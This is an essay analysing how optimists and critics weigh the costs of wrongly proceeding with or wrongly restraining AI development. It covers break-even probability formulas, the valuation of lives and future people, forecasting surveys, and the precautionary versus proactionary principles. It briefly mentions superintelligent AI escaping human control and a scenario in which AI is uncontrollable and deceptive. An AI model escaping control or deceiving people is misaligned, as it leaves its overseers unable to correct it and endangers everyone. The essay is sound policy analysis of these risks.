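# How optimists weigh the costs of being wrong about catastrophic AI risk

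## What are the two ways of being wrong about AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) leads to a disaster on the scale of human extinction. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) describes two ways this could happen. People could use a very capable system to make a weapon, such as a virus worse than smallpox. A system far more intelligent than any human could also escape human control. Jones also lists possible benefits of the same technology, including nearly free clean energy and cures for cancer. Experts disagree about how likely the disaster is and, separately, about what to do at any given likelihood.

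Optimists in this debate either think catastrophe is unlikely or accept a higher risk of it because of the benefits they expect. Many oppose strong precautions such as a pause (a deliberate halt or delay in developing or deploying the most capable systems). Their critics reply that the worst outcome is too bad to gamble on.

The usual name for that outcome is existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Bostrom defines existential risks as risks that intelligent life from Earth will die out early, or will survive but permanently lose most of what its future could have held. The word "early" matters because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, if only through the heat death of the universe. The second half of the definition covers survivors living under hostile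 machines, but Bostrom also includes a humanity that never reaches advanced technology, so a permanent ban on AI could in principle count as an existential catastrophe too.

### Four outcomes, two errors

Society has to choose before it knows whether advanced AI would prove catastrophic. Crossing the two possibilities with the two choices gives four outcomes.

| | AI would be catastrophic | AI would be safe and beneficial |
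| --- | --- | --- |
| Society goes ahead | Error of proceeding: catastrophe | Society gets the benefits |
| Society holds back | Society avoids the catastrophe | Error of holding back: society forgoes the benefits |

The error of proceeding is going ahead with AI that turns out to cause a catastrophe, and the error of holding back is restricting or delaying AI that would have been safe and beneficial. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, describes these as a regulator's mistaken green light and mistaken red light. The precautionary principle leans toward avoiding the first error, since it permits or requires action against a serious threat before anyone has proved it. The proactionary principle leans toward avoiding the second by protecting the freedom to innovate.

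Official documents recognize both errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to shape, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm, while acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. An optimist would say this understates the harm of acting too early, because losing everything AI would have done for people in the meantime matters far more than having bad rules.

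### The break-even rule

The standard way to compare the two errors is by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may house a hungry lion. It makes sense to stay out if the expected harm of going in exceeds the expected benefit, even though the cave may well be empty.

Let *p* be the probability that AI proves catastrophic, *B* the benefit that society forgoes by holding back from safe AI, and *C* the loss in a catastrophe. Count holding back as zero. Going ahead then yields *B* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *C* with probability *p*, so its expected value is

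(1 − *p*)*B* − *pC*.

This is positive when *B* is greater than *p*(*B* + *C*), which means that going ahead has the higher expected value when

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *C*).

Suppose the catastrophe is 100 times as bad as the benefits are good, so that *B* = 1 and *C* = 100. The break-even probability is 1/101, or about 1 percent. At a risk of 0.5 percent, going ahead is worth about 0.5 in these units. At 2 percent, it is worth about −1. If *C* is 10,000 instead, the break-even probability falls to 1/10,001, or about 0.01 percent. Once *C* is much larger than *B*, each tenfold increase in *C* cuts the acceptable risk about tenfold.

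The same arithmetic applies to risks other than extinction. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives an example in which a false alarm carries a loss of 20, a missed event carries a loss of 80, and the event has a probability of 30 percent. The expected loss from error is 0.7 × 20 = 14 with precautions and 0.3 × 80 = 24 without them, so taking precautions is better. The break-even probability is 20 percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models companies or countries racing to build advanced AI. It includes a condition for going ahead that reduces to the rule above when the cost of the investment and the rival's share of the prize are both set to zero.

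In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a paper about AI risk, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a potential failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude upper bound on acceptable risk, at roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights.

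Under the break-even rule, a limit of one in 10 million is right only if *C* is about 10 million times *B*. That may be true, but it is a claim about the benefits as much as about the catastrophe, and Price's comparison does not include an estimate of the benefits. Optimists and their critics tend to misunderstand each other on this point. The critics' central claim, the catastrophic asymmetry, is that wrongly proceeding is so much worse and harder to reverse than wrongly holding back that it should dominate the choice. In the formula, this means that *C*/*B* is enormous.

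The estimate of *p* also matters, and it can be badly wrong. Price recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. If *C* is 10,000 times *B*, a launch would be justified at the managers' figure but not at the engineers'.

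### What restraint actually removes

The break-even rule compares full-speed AI development with a perfect and permanent stop, which hardly any real policy would achieve. Testing requirements and temporary pauses both leave some danger in place, and one country's ban does not bind the others.

So the rule needs a correction. Suppose that a measure lowers the probability of catastrophe from *p* to *q*, and that its expected cost, counting the benefits it delays or destroys, is *K*. The measure is worth taking when

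(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *K*.

If the measure removes the whole risk (*q* = 0) and forfeits the whole benefit of safe AI (*K* = (1 − *p*)*B*), this reduces to the break-even rule. Otherwise, the two can give different answers.

With *B* = 1 and *C* = 100 again, a risk of 0.5 percent is half the break-even probability, so going ahead beats giving up AI altogether. But if a testing requirement removed a fifth of that risk, or 0.1 percentage points, and sacrificed 2 percent of the benefits, it would prevent an expected loss of 0.1 while giving up 0.02 in benefits. Even someone who is relaxed about AI should want that requirement. Using a much fuller economic model, Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly conclude in *The Economics of p(doom)* that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on making AI safe.

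A restriction can fail the test even when the risk is 20 percent, some twenty times the break-even probability. Suppose a national halt would lower the risk only to 19.5 percent because other countries would carry on. The halt prevents an expected loss of 0.5, so it fails if it causes a loss of 0.6. The situation in this example is dreadful, and an effective worldwide stop would be worth almost any sacrifice, but the national halt makes things slightly worse. An optimist can therefore accept a frightening estimate of *p* and consistently oppose a given restriction, provided there are good grounds for thinking that *p* − *q*, the reduction in risk, is small. That claim needs as much evidence as the estimate of *p* does.

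The effect of a measure may also be hard to predict. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a world in which full-speed development carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Even there, the effect of a pause on the total risk depends on when it starts and how much safety research people do while it lasts. Jones also accounts for effectiveness in a formula for safety spending, where the right amount depends on the product of the spending's effectiveness, the size of the risk, and the value of people's remaining lives. In the baseline case, Jones assumes that no amount of money could remove more than half of the risk. Most of the scenarios favor spending, but the best amount is zero in some, essentially those that combine a low risk with an ineffective way of reducing it.

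Kaivanto concludes that asking whether precaution is justified makes no sense until someone names the precautionary measure, because the costs of both errors depend on it. In Kaivanto's model, if scientists cannot tell harmful AI from harmless AI at all, the regulator compares the expected costs of the two errors, which is the break-even rule again. If they have informative but inconclusive evidence, the best policy for a middle range of cost ratios is to wait and monitor.

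### What goes into B and C

To estimate *B* and *C*, an analyst has to make several choices, some of which can change the answer more than any dispute about *p*.

One choice is how to compare deaths with money. Governments use the value of a statistical life, the sum implied by what people pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current figure of $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Jones uses $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's economic output per person.

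Another is how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already rich. Economists call this parameter risk aversion and often write it as gamma (γ). In the common version, the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to consumption raised to the power γ. For someone who becomes ten times richer, the next dollar is worth a tenth as much as before if γ is 1, and a hundredth as much if γ is 2. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) gives the example of not needing a fourth flat-screen television. The parameter is called risk aversion because a person with such preferences turns down an even bet, since losing would lower their well-being more than winning would raise it. High risk aversion shrinks the part of *B* that comes from more consumption, but people still have a great deal to lose by dying.

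Discounting, which means counting later benefits for less than earlier ones, affects both sides. Jones uses a factor of 0.99 a year, so a benefit ten years away counts for about 90 percent of its full value and one a century away for about 37 percent. At that rate, a constant yearly benefit that lasts forever is worth only as much as 100 years of it without discounting. Discounting this way therefore removes nearly all of the distant future's value from *C*.

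The largest question is whose losses count. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that matter are those of people who exist now or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, people who will exist only if humanity survives matter too. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the step from peace to 99 percent is bigger than the step from 99 to 100 percent. Parfit thought the second step was far bigger, because it also eliminates everyone who would have lived later. Bostrom puts their number at 10^16 or more, assuming Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time.

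*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about an injunction against a physics experiment that might destroy the Earth, gives two estimates of what that destruction would cost. The first multiplies $5 million per life by the world's population, then about six billion, for a total of $30 quadrillion. The second multiplies $129,000 per year of life by the same population and by the number of years the Earth has left. If the Earth has a billion years left, the second estimate is about 26 million times the first.

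The same jump in *C* sharply lowers the break-even probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefits of AI are worth as much as saving 80 million lives. If *C* is the eight billion people now alive, the break-even probability is about 1 percent. If *C* is 10^16 lives, it is less than one in 100 million.

Bostrom's work contains both answers. The 2013 paper takes the impersonal view and concludes that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) takes the person-affecting view, compares building superintelligent AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Bostrom writes in a note to the online version that he originally planned to include the impersonal analysis as well and dropped it for length, so the difference between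 the papers does not reflect a change of mind.

The person-affecting and impersonal views are each compatible with either optimism or caution, though. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley count only people alive today. They put an American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster at about 1 percent over the next decade, and argue that this risk alone justifies much more prevention than governments now pay for. They object that the impersonal argument would have governments demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk.

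On the impersonal view, *B* can grow along with *C*. If AI would make every later life 1 percent better, its benefits are worth 10^14 lives, and the break-even probability is back at about 1 percent. But society loses all of those benefits only if it gives up AI permanently. A ten-year delay deprives future generations of them for ten years out of a billion, so on this view even a tiny reduction in risk would justify it. An optimist who counts future people and still opposes a delay therefore has to argue that the delay would not make AI safer, or that it would become permanent.

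## What do people with low risk estimates recommend?

People who oppose strong precaution on AI hold at least four different positions. Only some of them think the risk is low, and even they disagree with one another about what to do.

### Four optimist positions

Some consider the risk negligible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) notes that the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, put it below 1 percent in 2023. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) summarizes the reasoning he gave on the Lex Fridman podcast. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures. For example, an AI designed to manipulate people would have to get past each person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would work like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the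 industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He concludes that gradual development with countermeasures is enough protection.

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that companies should be free to build AI as fast as they can. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error.

An estimate below 1 percent does not by itself support either recommendation. If a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as the benefits are good, even a risk of 0.5 percent is fifty times too high. LeCun's case also depends on the claim that people will be able to correct failures as they happen. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whose own estimate is 99 percent, argued on the same podcast that people can recover from a breach of computer security but not from extinction.

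In the 2023 post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson favored continuing to build AI, but "with extreme caution". Aaronson gave a probability of about 2 percent that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and thought it at least as likely that the race would play a central part in saving humanity. (The first figure is separate from Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the risk of catastrophe Aaronson would accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions, which also happened to be 2 percent.) If AI is as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it, abandoning AI would not make extinction any less likely, and all the ordinary benefits would count in favor of going ahead. The recommendation is vague, though, and the first reader to comment on the post asked how extreme caution differs from ordinary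 caution.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and they do not base their own advice on one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organizational change will set the pace of the effects. They want a broad set of defenses, and write that resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, "must become central". They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but they oppose treating the status quo as a goal in itself, as when people resist self-driving cars that are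 safer than human drivers. Their advice makes sense over a wide range of probabilities, as long as some people would survive the disaster and be able to recover.

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom accepts that the risk may be large but argues that it can still be worth taking.

### Do policy views follow from the estimates?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing with the other side, while the typical concerned participant spent 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that this hardly changed anyone's mind. The skeptics' median probability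 that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
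| Such AI exists by 2100, but society does not deploy it widely | 20.4% | 4% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Despite the gap, several skeptics called their own numbers worryingly high. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25 percent chance, because both are "too damn high". That is right about any measure worth taking at 1 percent, but some measures demand sacrifices that only the higher estimate would justify. A measure that removes a tenth of the danger prevents 25 times as much expected harm at 25 percent as at 1 percent, so it can justify 25 times the sacrifice.

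The two groups also differed over what policy would achieve. All the concerned forecasters said they would lower their estimates if governments adopted a set of AI policies proposed by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser. Skeptics were generally more divided about what future events would mean, and more of them said a given event would not change their estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether governments had adopted Muehlhauser's policies would, on average, leave a typical skeptic and a typical concerned forecaster about 7 percent further apart.

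People's risk estimates influence their policy views partly by limiting how much good a restriction could do. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12 percent can expect even a perfect policy to reduce it by only 0.12 percentage points. For someone who puts it at 20 percent, a policy that removed less than a hundredth of the risk would achieve the same reduction.

People's forecasts also depend on how they expect society to respond. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited the policy response to AI. One went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because a slowdown had come to look more likely. The skeptics gave a one-in-five chance that society would build powerful AI but not deploy it widely, whether because of a coordinated decision, the cost or some other reason. Anyone who cites a low estimate as a reason to reject restraint should therefore check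 whether it already assumes that society will slow or limit AI.

The same problem affects more recent estimates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists several from current and former employees of AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone could share Williams's view and still be fairly optimistic about a well-regulated world.

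The 2023 debate is also old for this field. In the tournament before it, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that level in 2025.

Field asked experts when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. They could answer never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Preferred timing correlated strongly with how seriously respondents took the risk. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement with "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", while those who never wanted it averaged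 1.8.

However, people with low concern did not generally dismiss safety work. In Field's sample, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Because those shares add up to 120 percent, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Only 17 percent agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

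Field's survey had a response rate of about 10 percent, so its sample may not be typical. It also did not ask for a probability of catastrophe, and a correlation cannot show whether people want AI soon because they think it safe or think it safe because they want it. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, since respondents who knew less of its vocabulary worried less. But familiarity with one central concept had only a weak correlation (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation. Weeks spent on the arguments also barely changed the views of the skeptics in the 2023 debate.

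Some policy questions reveal little about how fast respondents want AI to be developed. In a newer survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) questioned 89 people who attended a talk by Soares at Harvard in March 2026. The median estimate of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment rose from 50 percent before the talk to 70 percent after it. When researchers put a similar question to AI experts in 2023, the median was 5 percent. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent at the Harvard talk. The audience was self-selected, and the survey did not ask about speed. The priority question is a poor substitute, because its wording comes from a 2023 statement signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all of which went on building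 more capable systems.

Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract 209 conclusions about existential risk from podcast interviews released between 2018 and March 2026. They compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, pair by pair, to find the root disagreements, meaning those that don't follow from another disagreement. On average, about 40 percent of the roots concerned what causes what, 26 percent concerned forecasts, 19 percent concerned present facts, and only 11 percent concerned values. LeCun and Yampolskiy fit this pattern, since both regard extinction as unacceptable.

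Values may matter more for policy than these results suggest. Koçak and colleagues sorted the conclusions by whether the speaker was optimistic or pessimistic about the risk, not by what the speaker wanted done. Values should play a small part in disagreements about risk, because how bad an outcome would be doesn't affect how likely it is. They can matter more once people agree on part of the forecast. In another comparison from the same study, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. Two of their four root disagreements are about causes, such as whether the gains will concentrate in a few hands. The other two are about values: whether the change is desirable on balance, and whether it calls for urgent policy. But this is only one pair, and values made up just 7 percent of the root disagreements in the jobs debate as a whole.

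### What remains once the estimate is fixed

People who all accepted Aaronson's 2 percent could still disagree about what the benefits are worth. Under the break-even rule, someone who thinks a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as the benefits are good would go ahead. Someone who thinks it would be 200 times as bad would not, because 2 percent is four times the highest risk acceptable under the rule.

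The dollar value placed on a life affects that ratio. The economist Joshua Gans, who takes the risk seriously but doubts the case for a slowdown, describes a conference where Jones presented the argument for safety spending. Another economist there, Judy Chevalier, inferred a value of about $750,000 per life from what society spends on protection from asteroids, though that figure may be low only because governments neglect asteroids. Jones uses $10 million. At the lower value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $7,500 to each person instead of $100,000. A catastrophe then counts for less relative to extra consumption, but AI's medical benefits are worth less too.

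People who agree on both the risk and the ratio can still disagree about how much a given restriction would lower the risk. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond making models safe and keeping them out of the wrong hands. Someone who expected access controls to work would reasonably put more effort into them.

Trust in government affects both how much a person expects a pause to reduce risk and how much harm they expect it to do. Someone who trusts regulators expects a pause to end once it has served its purpose, while someone who doesn't may expect officials to enforce it badly and then never lift it, so that a temporary pause does nearly as much harm as a permanent ban. None of the nine statements that Field asked experts to rate concerns trust in government, so the survey doesn't measure how much of the disagreement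 comes from it.

People with the same estimate can also reach different conclusions because of their ethical views, some of which have nothing to do with weighing benefits against deaths. In Field's survey, 57 percent agreed that some present or future AIs may have welfare that people should care about, and this belief had little connection with respondents' other opinions about AI. Aaronson's reluctance to fear AI was partly moral, because shackling or destroying a more intelligent being before it had harmed anyone reminded Aaronson of bullies who torment clever children. Aaronson called this an emotional answer. It applies about as well at a risk of 5 percent as at 2, but at 50 percent most people would probably think of self-defense rather than bullying.

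## Should a new technology have to prove itself safe first?

Nobody can currently prove that a superintelligent AI would be safe or that it would be catastrophic, so a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. Developers can't go ahead if they have to prove safety, but they can if their critics have to prove danger. Many optimists rely less on any estimate of the probability of catastrophe than on the principle that people who want to restrict a new technology should have to justify the restriction.

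### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle, which these optimists oppose, comes in weak and strong versions. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It holds that when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. It doesn't oblige anyone to act, and it doesn't support measures that cost more than they are worth. Applied to AI, it would let a government require safety tests before anyone had proved that an AI could escape human control.

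Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The law professor Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, quotes the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities "should not proceed" when people don't fully understand their potential adverse effects. A 2025 statement on superintelligence, described in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, takes a similar approach. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. They ask for consensus rather than proof, and the statement doesn't cover less capable AI.

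Critics usually attack the strong version of the precautionary principle. Sunstein calls the weak one "unobjectionable and important", sets it aside, and argues that the strong one forbids every option, including doing nothing. Other critics separate the two less carefully. The philosopher Max More, who devised the main rival principle, considers all versions biased against progress. But one of his complaints, that precaution treats restrictions as harmless, hardly applies to the Rio text, which covers only cost-effective measures.

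Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, presents a more moderate form of the strong version, which applies only to serious threats and treats regulation as a default that the developer can overturn. The regulation might be a warning label rather than a ban, and a law could let the developer avoid it by showing that the benefits exceed the risks. American drug approval already puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. For industrial chemicals, the law at the time put it on the government, which had to prove "unreasonable risk" before restricting a substance. Sachs reports that basic toxicity data did not exist for the vast majority of chemicals used in products such as cookware and toys. A company that doesn't have to show that its product is safe has little reason to test it, so the burden of proof affects how much evidence exists as well as how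 cases are decided when evidence is missing.

### More's proactionary principle

More developed the proactionary principle at the Extropy Institute, an organization that promoted using technology to overcome human limits such as aging. The principle grew out of the institute's 2004 Vital Progress Summit, whose keynote participants included the inventor Ray Kurzweil. More's *The Proactionary Principle* first appeared that year as a draft with seven rules. The July revision, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), has ten, although its introduction mentions nine. In November, More (2005) asked for comments on an almost final version, which also has ten.

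The first rule stays the same in substance throughout. Under it, the freedom to innovate is valuable, and "the burden of proof therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures". Most of the procedural rules would suit a cautious regulator just as well: use objective methods, consider every reasonable alternative, listen to everyone affected, keep the process simple, and revisit the decision later. Four other rules do more to determine which risks count.

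Triage puts known and proven threats to health and the environment ahead of hypothetical ones. More's reason is that money and attention are limited, so worrying about speculative dangers leaves less for diseases that are already killing people. That is sensible for a health budget, but a strict reading would put every unprecedented catastrophe last, however good the theoretical case for expecting it, because nobody can know or prove in advance that a new type of disaster will happen.

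Symmetrical treatment means judging technological risks on the same basis as natural ones and fully counting the benefits of technology. A chemical has the same effects whether a plant or a factory made it. For AI, this means that deaths from diseases that AI could have cured count as much as deaths that AI causes. The rule itself doesn't favor either side, but More still emphasizes the deaths that AI could prevent. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes a debate with the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky in which More stressed that aging is killing everyone now alive and that artificial general intelligence could help.

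Proportionality allows restrictions only if the potential harm has "both significant probability and severity", and it requires them to be in proportion to the probable effects. The typical skeptic in the 2023 forecasting debate put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12 percent. If that is too low to count as significant, proportionality forbids restrictions no matter how bad the outcome would be. Yet under the break-even rule, a risk that small can still be too high if the catastrophe is bad enough. Proportionality also requires discounting harms that people can adapt to, but this discount would not apply to extinction because nobody can adapt to it.

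Under the prioritization rule, people rank threats when they choose among measures against unwanted side effects. More merged triage into this rule in the November version, and the merged rule's priorities conflict when the threat is a small risk of extinction from AI.

| Priority in More's November 2005 text | Effect on a small risk of extinction from AI |
| --- | --- |
| Human and other intelligent life over other species | Raises its priority |
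| Non-lethal threats to human health over purely environmental threats | Little bearing |
| Immediate threats over distant ones | Depends on when dangerous AI might arrive |
| Known and proven threats over hypothetical ones | Lowers its priority |
| More certain threats over less certain ones | Lowers its priority |
| Irreversible or persistent impacts over transient ones | Raises its priority |

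More tells decision-makers to prefer the measure with the highest "expectation value", or expected value, and in the same sentence presents the last two priorities as ways of finding it. But the two priorities can lead to different choices.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two measures. The first would certainly prevent $1 billion in losses from AI-assisted fraud, which the victims could eventually earn back. The second would reduce the probability of extinction by one in a million. The first has the more certain benefit, but only the second addresses an irreversible loss. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the second would prevent 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, that is worth $80 billion, so the second measure has the higher expected value. If it reduced the probability by only one in a billion, it would prevent eight expected deaths, worth $80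 million, and the fraud measure would be better.

In this example, the probabilities already account for certainty and the size of the loss already accounts for irreversibility, so giving either one extra priority counts it twice. When the economist Bryan Caplan praised More's rules in a post at Econlib (2007), a reader suggested adding "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal) because the priorities could otherwise be dangerously misleading. With that addition the priorities are reasonable, but they no longer decide the case of extinction, where other things are far from equal.

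### Later versions

In *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly reduced More's ten rules to five: anticipate problems, keep testing, rank the risks (including natural ones), compensate people quickly for harm, and redirect harmful technologies rather than ban them. Kelly argues that nobody can ever prove a technology safe, because its most important effects may not appear until it is in wide use. People first worried that cars would blow up or that their brakes would fail, but the greater dangers were pollution and road deaths, which testing a single car would not have revealed.

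This is a good argument against relying on laboratory tests, and it applies to AI, since millions of users will try things that no tester thought of. But it is also a reason for caution, because if the worst effects appear only when a technology is nearly everywhere, people discover them when it is hardest to withdraw. There was still time to add seat belts to cars, but if the late effect of AI is that humans lose control of it, there may be no opportunity to fix it.

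In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, the sociologist Steve Fuller says people are better served by embracing risk as an opportunity than by fearing it as a threat. He would make the proactionary principle the general rule and allow precaution only as a side constraint, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to impose it. He also says proactionaries think about compensation where supporters of precaution tend to see irreversible loss.

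Compensation works when someone survives to receive it. An essay hosted by the Lifeboat Foundation applies the same attitude to Bostrom's work on existential risk, which it calls "precautionary rather than proactionary". The essay argues that a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. Even if that is right, extinction being less likely doesn't make it any easier to compensate, and the people killed in a smaller disaster would get nothing either.

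The policy analyst Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation". He defines it in the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) as the view that the law should generally permit experiments and deal with problems later, unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will seriously harm society. His book *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) makes the argument at length. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he says that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and cars, which became safer through trial and error. The article still allows for testing, certification and some regulation.

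For AI, much depends on how one reads Thierer's exception. Someone who considers a 2 percent chance of extinction a compelling case could accept his whole framework and still support a pause, while someone who requires proof that the harm *will* occur could not. The quoted wording fits the second reading better, but under that reading even an invention with a 40 percent chance of killing everyone would be allowed.

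Andreessen (2023) goes furthest in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, calling the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and saying it would have prevented "virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". This is a poor description of the Rio text, though it might be true of a rule that demanded proof of no harm. In an earlier essay for his investment firm, a16z, he puts the burden of proof on people who warn about extinction. He asks what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was near. He rejects the answer that nobody can prove extinction won't happen.

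Andreessen's last question is a good one, because a government can't write a sensible rule for when to stop without some idea of the warning signs. But the claim that people will keep control of far more capable AI is also a prediction, and he doesn't propose a test that could prove it wrong in time. He demands evidence only from people who warn of catastrophe, which is reasonable only if the burden of proof is theirs.

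### Trial and error when failure could be final

More applied his principle to AI in a 2023 essay on existential risk and "existential opportunity". In *The rise of AI*, the futurist Wood (2023) quotes the essay's main objection to precautionary regulation, which is that forbidding trial and error reduces both learning and benefits. Wood replies that it can make sense to allow local failures that cause "harm" and learn from them, but that developers need to understand the danger before they proceed if a failure could be global and cause "ruin". He doesn't want to stop all advanced AI. He compares the problem to crossing a dangerous river to reach a fertile valley, where travelers can look for a better crossing or build a bridge instead of giving up or rushing in.

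Wood also objects to how More's essay presents the case for catastrophe. The essay borrows a list of eight conditions, including that the AI is uncontrollable, deceptive and self-improving, and suggests that all of them must hold. If the conditions were independent and each had a 50 percent probability, the combined probability would be only about 0.4 percent. Wood answers that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, so the probabilities of these routes add up. Five separate routes with a 1 percent probability each come to about 5 percent. This also affects the burden of proof, because establishing all eight claims is much harder than showing that at least one of several routes is possible.

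Replying in the comments, More conceded that adding makes sense for the full range of AI risks and said he had been uneasy about multiplying, but he still thought a list of obstacles was mostly the right way to assess the specific scenario of AI doom. He denied wanting AI as fast as possible without safety measures. In his essay he recommends holding creators and users liable for harm and using product recalls and insurance, and he pointed out that some of his measures would slow development. He opposes a central AI agency because he thinks such agencies have bad incentives and tend to serve the industries they regulate, and he cites American nuclear regulation as an example.

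That is a serious objection to one way of regulating AI, but it doesn't answer Wood's point about ruin. Liability works poorly for extinction because nobody would be left to sue. It also has a limit well short of extinction, since a company can't pay more than it owns. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, or 80,000 times the value of a company worth $1 trillion. Liability and insurance could still make companies fix smaller failures, which might prevent a larger one, but they would do less about a danger that gives no warning.

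### What a burden of proof can settle

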